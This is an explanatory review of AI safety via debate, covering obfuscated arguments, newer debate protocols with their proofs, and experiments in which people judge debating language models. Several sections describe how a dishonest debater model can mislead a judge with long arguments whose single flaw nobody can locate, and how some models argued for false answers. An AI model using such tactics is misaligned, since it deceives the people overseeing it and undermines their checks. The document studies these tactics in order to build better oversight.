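Barnes and Christiano didn't think Alice would fool the judge in this example. Bob's proof is much easier to check than her claims about factors, so he might persuade the judge that any mistake in it would have been found. The judge could then treat Alice's failure to find one as evidence for the proof, but wouldn't treat Bob's failure to find a factor as evidence for her claims. They expected this to be harder in practical cases, and noted that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

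A reader of *Debate update* proposed that the debaters argue about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried about how Bob would make his case. Bob might have learned from solving many physics problems that ones like this get messy if you think about forces instead of energy. That could be a good reason for him to distrust Alice's approach, but the judge hasn't solved those problems and can't check his experience.

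Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge can understand, so that Bob could quote any unsupported sentence. Barnes replied that this works only if the arguments are short enough to write out. In the complexity analogy, writing everything out limits debate to MA, roughly the class NP with a judge who can also make random checks.

### Why not reject long arguments?

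The judge could refuse to believe any long argument whose steps all have to be right. This would stop Alice, but some true answers have only long arguments in their favour. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments about their physics problems, each had around 30 statements before it was half finished. Where the arguments ended, the two sides' confidence in a statement never differed by more than about 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

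Suppose now that Alice is honest and her argument has 100 steps, all of them correct. Bob is lying, and says that there is a mistake somewhere but he can't find it. The judge hears almost the same debate as before. If sound and obfuscated arguments are equally common, the judge starts out 50% confident that this one is sound. A step picked at random will pass inspection every time in a sound argument, and 99% of the time in an obfuscated one. If one step passes, the judge's confidence should rise to

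$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.99} \approx 50.3\%$$

and if ten different steps pass, it should still be only about 53%.

A judge who accepts all such arguments will be fooled by the obfuscated ones, but one who rejects them all will also reject sound arguments. Rejecting them all also lets Bob dishonestly defeat a sound argument just by saying that it must contain a mistake. Barnes later explained, in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), that judges could always avoid being fooled by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, but she worried about losing the honest arguments that look the same.

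Being cautious about each step doesn't solve this. If an honest debater is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps, the chance that all of them are right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, the debater would need to be about 99.9% sure of every step.

### What debate had taken for granted

The assumption that a debater can find the flaw in a false argument fails in these examples. Bob cannot find the flaw in Alice's argument, even though he has every reason to expose her and the judge can evaluate any single step. Kovařík and Carey describe a different problem, in which a debater has a rebuttal to a misleading argument, but it takes so long to give that the judge runs out of patience. A more patient judge would not help Bob, because he has no rebuttal.

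As Barnes and Christiano describe it, the hope was that AI systems wouldn't need unlimited computing power to find the part of a huge argument that mattered, because they would have clever ways of thinking about it. But an expert may know that an answer is right for reasons that have little to do with any argument a layperson could follow. Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in an answer far more often than they can write an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson. The expert's ways of thinking may not help find a mistake in the version written for a layperson.

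Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with counting. Suppose Alice and Bob both know how many numbers in a huge range have some property, but can only estimate the count for most smaller ranges. Alice overstates the total by 1,000 and splits the excess evenly between the two halves of the range, where the estimates are too imprecise to reveal it. Bob has to pick a half at random, and Alice splits the excess in that half the same way. Each choice roughly halves the excess in the range under dispute, so after ten choices it is about one. If that range is still too large for Bob to count exactly, he probably won't find the remaining error, even though he knew the correct total for the full range from the start.

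Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when checking steps at random would be good enough. Random checks are enough if the argument is short, or if its conclusion is false only when many steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments like these.

If so, the equilibrium claim fails for the other arguments. A debater who cares only about winning has no reason to prefer the truth if an obfuscated argument for a falsehood does almost as well.

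### How often does this happen?

Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and published three, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws without checking every statement. Dishonest debaters also used such arguments in free-form debates, but it was less clear that they needed to, because they had so many other ways to cause confusion.

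This evidence is suggestive, but nobody measured how often the tactic succeeds. Barnes told a reader that other experts hadn't systematically tried to find the flaws. In a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, she said the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that the tactic works. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that somebody who practised could get good at it. She didn't think other people should necessarily be convinced, but she was pessimistic herself and thought debate was significantly less powerful than the team had hoped.

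Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) treat the evidence as stronger in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the earlier debates, suggest that debaters are likely to drift towards it in some settings, and propose new rules meant to prevent it. In her comments the same year, Barnes was more open to the possibility that the problem is rare. She thought it plausible that her recipe doesn't work for every claim, and that her honest debaters had used the wrong tactics. They might have done better with several independent lines of evidence, so that no single mistake could defeat their case.

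Milder versions of this problem may be common. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. It probably has many bugs, but a reviewer will struggle to find them, and the programmer may not know where they are either. In the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one participant guessed that weak obfuscated arguments "occur often", for instance when Alice gives the best answer she has found so far but suspects that more work would turn up a better one. Bob could usually win in such cases if he had more time. Factoring is unusual because he may still fail to find the flaw after a great deal of extra work.

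Later experiments don't settle the matter. Irving wrote in 2025 that they had been underpowered to detect the problem. Some were also poorly suited to finding it. The debates that Michael and colleagues ran, for example, were only about a story of around 28,000 characters, which an honest debater could reread. Buhl and colleagues nevertheless regard obfuscated arguments as the main way that debate could fail to give the answer a full examination would give. The UK's AI Security Institute is still looking for a way to measure the risk, and in *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* it asks researchers to assemble a set of questions on which a dishonest system could use the tactic successfully.

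## Can the rules of debate give the honest side its advantage back?

Barnes and Christiano tried several sets of rules and found none that reliably stopped a liar who doesn't know where the flaw in their own argument is. Since 2023, theorists have proposed three more sets under which such a liar provably loses, even when the honest debater has limited computing power, but each of these three gives up some honest arguments.

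### Writing everything out

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. One of their examples is an AI system that drafts contracts. Every passage has to be right, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. But it would be far too expensive to have a lawyer read the whole of every contract the system writes in training.

The theory treats human judgment as a black box. Anyone can ask it a yes-or-no question, but nobody can see how it reaches an answer. The debaters are language models that know a lot about what people think, so the theory assumes they can predict the answers. When it measures how much work a debate takes, it counts only the questions that real people answer. The simplest version has the same three moves as the cross-examination in *Debate is efficient with your time*. Here, Alice writes out her own argument in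 full, including what she predicts a person would say wherever it depends on human judgment. Bob then points to one step, and the judge checks only that step, asking a person at most one question about it. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it isn't.

Alice can't hide a flaw this way, because Bob can check every step himself just by reading the argument through. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and needs computing time only roughly proportional to $T \log T$ for an argument with $T$ steps. Irving and colleagues had to assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but under these rules it can be proved.

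People don't always agree, so another version has Alice give a probability for each human judgment. Suppose she is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, the judge puts the question to many people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

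Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument, so this version needs a further condition. If Alice's probabilities are all within some margin of the true ones, the chance of reaching the conclusion may change by at most $K$ times that margin. The number of human judgments grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the argument. Even if $K$ is 1, the published rules call for about 20 million judgments on the disputed step, although a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

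The larger drawback is that Alice has to write out an argument that a person could, in principle, check from start to finish. A model may have learned from an enormous amount of text how to solve a problem quickly, and an argument that people could follow might be nearly as long as that text. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains the appeal of writing out only part of the argument. Suppose Alice solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 simpler steps to justify to a person. The full argument has a million steps. If Bob could pick one of her steps for her to justify, she would have to write only 2,000. But Bob may not know which step is wrong, in which case Alice can use an obfuscated argument again.

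The same post describes a way for Bob to test whether Alice knows what she claims to know. In the RSA example, she claims to know that certain ranges contain no factor of a huge number. Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of her about the result. If the copy claims to know that a range containing one of his primes has no factor, he can prove it wrong. A reader objected that the copy could say it didn't know. One of the researchers replied that they had no way to make the idea work, because they couldn't yet define when two problems are similar enough for ignorance about one to be evidence of ignorance about the other.

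### Making Alice find the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false step. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right. She splits that sub-claim in turn, and they continue until they reach a sub-claim simple enough for the judge to decide.

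Suppose Bob assigned probability $p$ to a sub-claim. Let $v$ be 1 if the sub-claim is true and 0 if it is false. Alice scores $v - p$ if she said his number was too low, $p - v$ if she said it was too high, and nothing if she said it was about right. Bob loses whatever she gains. The judge provides $v$ in the last round. In earlier rounds, $v$ comes from Bob's own probabilities for the next set of sub-claims, so Alice scores by predicting how he will contradict himself.

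Now take an obfuscated argument with 100 steps, of which one is wrong. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and that each has a 99% chance of being right. For simplicity, suppose the judge can check whichever step Alice picks. If she says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 when the step is right and loses 0.99 when it is wrong. Since she doesn't know where the mistake is, her average score is

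$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0$$

Saying that 99% is too high also scores zero on average. Alice won 99 in 100 of these debates when Bob had to find the mistake, but now she has to find it and can't. She could also earn a bonus at the start if Bob agreed with her main answer, but he knows it is false.

For the general case, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, with not much more computing power than she has. In their proof, Bob starts with a guess and corrects it wherever Alice could spot a consistent error. After a limited number of corrections, she can't spot any more. But this procedure can't be run, because each correction uses the right answers, which nobody has. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and training would still have to find him. The computing power he needs also grows exponentially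 with the number of sub-claims, so the proof covers only splits into a few parts at a time, not 100.

Bob must also know what Alice knows. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about the protocol asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models with access to the same knowledge.

### Why honest arguments have to be stable

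These rules make things harder for an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 steps of her argument are right, but Bob dishonestly gives each an independent 99% chance of being right, so the conclusion again looks only about 37% likely. His estimate is 63 percentage points too low for the conclusion but only one point too low for each step, so Alice gains just 0.01 whichever step she picks.

To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require an honest Alice to use a stable decomposition, whose conclusion doesn't flip if a few sub-claims are wrong. The July 2026 version of their paper, which corrects an error in the original main theorem, measures stability by a number $\rho$ (rho). Bob's error about the conclusion may be at most $\rho$ times his largest error about a sub-claim, so a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. Each round then counts $\rho$ times as much as the one before. Bob can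 gain a little at the start by denying a true claim, but he eventually has to admit the truth or face the judge, and by then the stakes are high enough to wipe out that gain.

Alice can make an argument stable by collecting independent pieces of evidence and drawing the conclusion that most of them support. Scientists do something similar when they combine many studies, then leave out one at a time to see whether the conclusion holds. But the rules don't check that the evidence is independent, so somebody has to. Ten studies that use the same faulty data amount to one piece of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge could tell if evidence is independent.

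Alice needs a stable argument to win when she is honest. If she lies, Bob can stop her whether or not her argument is stable, and she gains nothing on average. So when the only good argument for a true answer is unstable, the debate may not reward Alice for giving that answer, but she still can't expect to gain by lying.

### Barnes's doubt

Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think the result should be a "substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading. She still worried about losing honest arguments, and the new rules don't solve her original examples. Any argument in which errors can accumulate fails the stability requirement, including a proof in which every step has to be right.

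Irving agreed with her and hoped for more experiments with people. In their post, he and Brown-Cohen also acknowledge that they hadn't settled whether most questions have stable arguments. Another researcher, Jacob Pfau, suggested that the result should still change the minds of people who hadn't realised that only honest arguments were at stake.

Barnes seems right that the result doesn't show how often the problem arises. But it does improve on the crude defence of rejecting every long argument, because an honest debater with a stable argument can now win.

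The protocol also has to work with real models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play the prover and the estimator on questions about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without clearly improving, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Larger models, with three and eight billion parameters, did no better. The provers often wrote sub-claims that had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and in a sample debate the estimator gave probabilities near 50% although it could read the passage.

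Guan and Hou blame this failure on a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn. They write that the failure doesn't refute the theory and isn't just a matter of scale. Their evidence about scale is weak, since even their largest model was small by 2026 standards and trained for only about 120 rounds. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments. Their experiment mainly shows that a model must be able to split a claim sensibly before anyone can test these rules on it.

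### Letting Bob object to fragile arguments

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give Bob a simpler job. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can then pick a sub-claim for her to defend next, or show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once.

In their example, an AI system has written a research paper and says that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept this if most of the correct, published papers on the subject support it. If there are 99 papers, Alice needs 50, and she says that 66 support her. If she is lying about the conclusion, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17 in 66 chance of catching her, slightly more than 1 in 4. Ten independent picks would catch her about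 95% of the time.

If she says that exactly 50 papers support her, one false entry overturns the conclusion. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, he can instead object that her claim is too fragile.

Fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the study of how many queries an algorithm needs, extends this idea from majority votes to any way of combining sub-claims. Suppose Alice chooses at random which of her answers will be false, always making enough of them false to flip the conclusion. To hide her lies as well as possible, she keeps the highest chance that any one answer is false as low as she can. Fractional block sensitivity is 1 divided by that chance. With 66 papers, her best strategy is to pick 17 answers at random and make them false, so each has a 17 in 66 chance of being false and the sensitivity is $66/17$, or about 3.9.

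Bob can calculate the same number from his own side. Call a set of sub-claims sensitive if changing Alice's answers to all of them would flip her conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i$ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive set $S$ add up to at least 1, and makes the total as small as he can:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{where}\quad \sum_{i \in S} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every sensitive set } S$$

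He gives each of the 66 papers a weight of $1/17$. The smallest possible total weight is the fractional block sensitivity, which is the same $\rho$ that measures stability in prover-estimator debate.

If $\rho$ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. Suppose Alice's conclusion is false, and consider all the answers she got wrong. Correcting them would flip her conclusion, so they form a sensitive set and their weights add up to at least 1. The chance that Bob picks one of them is therefore

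$$\sum_{i \text{ wrong}} \frac{t_i}{\rho} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}$$

If he does, Alice has to defend a false sub-claim, and the same thing happens one level down. Over $d$ levels, the chance that she is still defending something false when the judge steps in is at least

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{\rho} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{\rho}}_{d \text{ times}} = \rho^{-d}$$

The table compares three arguments, assuming for the last column that Alice splits claims in the same way at every level.

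| What Alice says | $\rho$ | Chance of catching a lie, one level | Chance of catching a lie, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support her, and she needs 50 | 3.9 | at least 26% | at least 1 in 59 |
| 50 of 99 papers support her, and she needs 50 | 50 | at least 2% | at least 1 in 125,000 |
| All 100 steps of her argument are right | 100 | at least 1% | at least 1 in a million |

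If Alice is honest and her argument is stable, she wins every run of the debate, so a single loss exposes a lie. With 66 papers and three levels, about 270 runs would catch a lie 99% of the time, which is far less work than checking all 970,299 claims at the bottom of the full tree.

This relies on the judge making no mistakes at the bottom of the tree. If the judge were wrong about 2 claims in 100, an honest Alice would lose about 2% of runs, more than the 1.7% that the theorem guarantees a liar would lose. Having several people judge each claim would reduce random mistakes, but not errors they all share.

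### What each guarantee promises

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, Alice, commits to a strategy and the other, Bob, then chooses the best reply. Bob can beat any dishonest strategy Alice might choose, but he may need a different strategy each time, and it may depend on hers in a complicated way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times in training for every update to Alice, so that he keeps up with her. Their guarantee also holds only on average over many questions.

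Li and colleagues offer a dominant-strategy guarantee, meaning each debater has a strategy that works whatever the other does. Bob works out the weights and picks a sub-claim at random. If Alice's answer is true and she has a stable argument for it, she splits her claim correctly and tells the truth. The guarantee holds for each question separately. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable, but they haven't trained any models this way.

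Under these rules, Bob doesn't need to know anything about the subject. He has to work out how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, but not which of them are false. For stable arguments, the honest side gets its advantage from well-aimed random checks rather than from an opponent who can recognize a lie. This matches what Barnes and Christiano had concluded about random checks.

It may even be possible to do without the opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, one of them truthful. In their methods, a single AI system proves its answer to a much weaker checker. If the answer would stay the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human judgments behind it changed, their most efficient method needs a number of judgments roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. However, the whole computation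 has to be fixed in advance, while Alice can decide how to split each claim during the debate.

### A limit on better rules

Li and colleagues also proved that better rules can't save much more work if they treat human judgment as a black box. Suppose somebody has to decide whether Alice's conclusion is true by asking $m$ questions about the claims at the bottom of her tree. To be right with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, whether the conclusion is true or false, they need

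$$m \ge (1 - 2\varepsilon)\rho^d$$

where $\rho$ is now the lowest sensitivity of any split in the tree. For 90% reliability on a single chain of 100 steps, this means at least 80 questions.

To see why, take a case where the conclusion is true. Many different sets of answers would each make it false if they changed, and the checker can't watch them all closely. Li and colleagues show that for at least one of these sets, the checker has at most an $m/\rho^d$ chance of asking about any answer in it. If only those answers change, the conclusion becomes false, but the checker will usually see the same answers as before. Alice can't help the checker tell the two cases apart, because she might say the same things in both.

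The bound is on the total number of questions that Bob and the judge ask, including those Bob answers by predicting what a person would say. So it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge needs only one human answer but Bob has to check every step.

Getting past the limit would require using knowledge of how human judgment works. Chen and colleagues show that if the black box followed a simple enough mathematical formula (a polynomial of low degree), a checker with limited time could verify a whole computation by querying it once. Databases can be put into this form. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the classic methods for opening up a black box would work on people, because a protocol would more or less have to read the code behind their judgments.

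### Which arguments remain out of reach?

Long arguments that depend on every step are still a problem, but there are ways to handle some of them. If Alice can write out the whole argument, doubly-efficient debate can handle it. If the argument is mathematical, she may not need human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and saving debate for claims that rest on noisier evidence.

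That leaves arguments that are too long to write out, depend on human judgment and can fail from a single mistake. Li and colleagues don't see this as much of a loss, because they think people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy judgments and would collapse if one were wrong. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that an answer isn't very meaningful if changing a few human judgments would change it.

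This is reasonable for a review of the evidence on caffeine, but less so for a contract. Whether a contract is safe to sign can depend on one clause, so the claim that it is safe is fragile even when true. Asking several people about each clause makes each judgment more reliable, but the conclusion still depends on every clause.

Debaters may also know things that they can't break down into evidence a person could judge. Barnes mentions a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. It may be right about what a sentence means but have no compact, stable argument for it. Pfau proposed testing a milder case, in which models debate whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the proof, not the judge. The dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which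 proof is more natural. Pfau couldn't say what independent evidence for that would look like.

Barnes still hoped for rules that could accept some long, fragile arguments. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed step in a proof is true, so they would know where to look for a mistake, but nobody would know where to look in the factoring example. A protocol that could tell these situations apart could accept the mathematicians' proof without accepting Alice's claims about factors. Nobody has yet found such a protocol, but the lower bound doesn't rule one out. The bound assumes that Bob can learn whether a claim is true only by asking, and he would have other ways to tell when checking a mathematical proof.

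## Do people side with the truth when language models debate?

Every protocol in the last section ends with a person judging one small claim. The experiments with human judges use a simpler setup in which two debaters argue for a few rounds and a person who has followed the whole exchange picks a side. Judges have sided with the truth about 58% to 88% of the time, depending on the study, but they haven't always been more accurate than they would have been alone.

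### Two early failures

In the earliest experiments, people wrote the arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. They paid experienced writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, and to select a few lines of the text in support. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds per question to choose between the two answers. They saw only the text on some questions, the text and the selected lines on others, and the text, the lines and the arguments on the rest.

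The selected lines made the workers more accurate, but the arguments didn't. Workers did best when they saw the lines alone. This design is informative because it separates the evidence a debate brings up from what the debaters say about it, which most later experiments can't do.

One possible reason for the failure is that neither argument responded to the other. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round in which writers attacked the opposing argument. The researchers also kept only the better half of a pool of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges could decline to answer. When the rules gave them less reason to decline, those who answered were right 81% of the time without arguments and 78% of the time after reading the arguments and counter-arguments,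 a difference that could be due to chance.

The true side won nearly four in five of these debates, but the debates did not make the judges more accurate. The judges could read the story themselves and could already do well alone.

### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael and colleagues used the same kind of question but let only the debaters read the story. This imitates a future in which AI systems know things their supervisors don't.

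The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, both debated and judged. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = .04). The best possible score was probably around 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

A judge who hasn't read the story needs a way to tell honest claims about it from invented ones. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. A liar could therefore quote a line out of context but couldn't pass off an invented line as a genuine quotation, and the opponent could respond by quoting the next line. The digit experiment had a similar rule for pixels.

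Quotations can also help a judge assess a claim that no quotation can prove, such as that something is absent from a story. Parrish and colleagues used a question about an alien ship. The liar argued that the ship was taking its passengers to bounty hunters, and the honest writer pointed out that the story never mentions any. A single quotation could disprove the honest writer's claim, so if the liar has read the story and doesn't produce one, the judge has good reason to think that none exists. The judge made the same inference in the Facebook example, when Bob couldn't name a larger group of friends.

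This may be why the debates were quicker, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies. The debates also revealed only 3.5% of the story. Consultants quoted more per round than debaters. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants had to rely on quotations because judges had no other reason to trust them, whereas a debater's claim became more credible when the opponent couldn't refute it.

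Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. An opponent adds little protection if the consultant is bad at defending wrong answers, as GPT-4 was. Judges were right in 87% of the consultancies where it defended the wrong answer, and in only 74% of those where it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

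Michael and colleagues see some evidence for the scaling claim here. When skilled people replaced GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies. But this compares only two kinds of debater, and either change could be due to chance. Michael and colleagues also warn that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies. In the human debates, a third of the judges' mistakes came from stopping too soon, either after one round or right after changing their minds, before anyone could answer the point that had persuaded them.

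Khan and colleagues found stronger support for the scaling claim. Their judges couldn't read the story either, and they were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. According to Quanta Magazine, model judges were right 76% of the time with debaters optimised for persuasion, compared with 54% without a debate. Human judges were right up to 88% of the time.

These gains are large, but some may come from the quotations rather than the arguing. Many real disputes lack anything like a quotation that both sides have to accept.

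### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as the topic because people have strong feelings about it, unlike a science fiction story they haven't read. They recruited 68 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

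The judges assessed factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They first said whether they thought a claim was true and how sure they were. Then they followed three rounds of argument between two copies of GPT-4o, with a chance to ask questions, and answered again. The debaters could cite web pages that the judges couldn't read. Some of these pages contained misinformation, so the debater defending the falsehood also had sources to cite.

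Over 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. The first figure comes from their own unaided answers, so the rise supports the claim that debate improves judges' accuracy. In 448 consultancies, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

According to the paper's summary, debate helped mainstream judges most, improving their accuracy by 15.2 points against 4.7 for sceptics. Those figures compare debate with consultancy. Compared with their own first answers, both groups gained about seven points from debate. The groups differed because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. The two groups started out almost equally accurate, so being sceptical about vaccines and masks didn't make people much worse at judging these particular claims.

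The comparison with consultancy has another weakness, because the debate judges were both practised and selected. All 68 people did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This doesn't undermine the comparison with the judges' own first answers, but the seven-point gain may apply only to careful judges.

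Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. The Brier score measures this by averaging the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who always said they were 50% sure would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.272 before the debates, slightly worse than constant 50% guesses, and 0.231 afterwards. Consultancy worsened their score from 0.266 to 0.335.

Rahman and colleagues tested climate claims only on model judges. Consultants who defended the wrong answer sharply lowered the judges' accuracy, while debate gave steadier results.

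### Debate without a hidden source

Carro and colleagues removed the information gap by having two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate from what they already knew, with no documents to consult. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. The five experiments had 507 participants, each of whom judged only one topic.

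A participant might first say whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. A more specific question would follow, about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (it did) or only funded research that it later abandoned. The participant then read a three-round debate about the specific question and answered it again.

In the main experiment, 38 of the 92 judges (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards (p = .028). Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant. Sixteen of them switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

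This is good evidence for the improvement claim, but weaker evidence for the win-rate claim. If 92 people guessed by tossing coins, 53 or more would be right about one time in eleven. Two more groups, of 127 and 105 people, also read debates and answered alone before a group discussion. They started close to 50% and gained 11 and 4 points, but neither gain is statistically significant on its own. Across all three groups, the true side won 190 of 324 debates, or 58.6%, which would be very unlikely by chance.

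Among the 45 judges in the main experiment who began with a false belief about the general topic, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so the false side still won more than half the time.

The rules may also have made lying harder than usual. Carro and colleagues required each debater to defend a matching position on the general topic, so that the two couldn't end up making the same claim in different words. The debater who denied the ban also had to deny that anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and the opponent could cite Concorde. Without this rule, the debater would probably have told a smaller lie.

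Even without the hidden source, the debaters had more information than the judges. Claude Opus 4.5 can recall far more about supersonic aircraft than most people can, and the participants weren't allowed to look anything up. Some of them may simply have learned about Concorde from the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to related questions. After a debate about one question, 89 people answered a different one on the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. The researchers read this as a sign that the benefit did carry over, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

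### Confidence and votes

Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose by 16 points, from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a 10-point rise from debate. After a debate, confidence did help predict whether a judge was right. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of judges were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who reported a confidence of 75 or more. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0%, and just over a quarter of the judgments met it.

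The highest accuracy came from combining judges. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Some of that gain is arithmetic. If each of three judges is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

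$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three judges each have an independent probability $p$ of being right, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time when $p$ is 60%, but only 42.5% when $p$ is 45%. Voting exaggerates whichever side is ahead, so the groups did worse than individuals when most judges were wrong and better once most were right. The people in these groups improved by 13 points individually, while their majority votes improved by 19.

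In the experiment where people discussed the question in small groups after the debate, their accuracy didn't improve (it went from 63.0% to 62.2%), but they became more confident.

### What debate adds to one adviser

Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both published figures detailed enough to calculate how often judges corrected a wrong answer and how often they abandoned a right one.

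| Experiment | Judgments | Right before | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 448 | 63.2% | 45% | 15% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 46% | 31% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate, main experiment | 92 | 41.3% | 35% | 11% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate, all three groups | 324 | 48.5% | 35% | 16% | 58.6% |
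| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 41% | 44% | 48.8% |

Far fewer people abandoned a right answer with debate than with consultancy, but debate didn't correct more mistakes in either study. A consultant who defends the truth can correct a mistaken judge without an opponent, but when a consultant defends a falsehood, no opponent challenges it.

The table also explains most of the difference between the two gains from debate, 16 points in the main experiment by Carro and colleagues and 7 in the study by Rahman and colleagues. Let $a$ be the share of judges who are right at the start, $f$ the share of wrong answers that debate corrects, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

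$$(1-a)f - as$$

At the main experiment's rates, judges who started at 63.2% would have gained about 6 points, close to what Rahman and colleagues found. The larger gain therefore came mostly from the lower starting point.

But a low starting point can't explain the whole effect. Judges who start at 41% would gain almost nine points just by guessing again, because guessing would move them towards 50%. But if they had been guessing, they would have changed right answers as often as wrong ones. They changed wrong answers more than three times as often, so something in the debates was pointing them towards the truth. In the consultancies, judges changed right and wrong answers at about the same rate.

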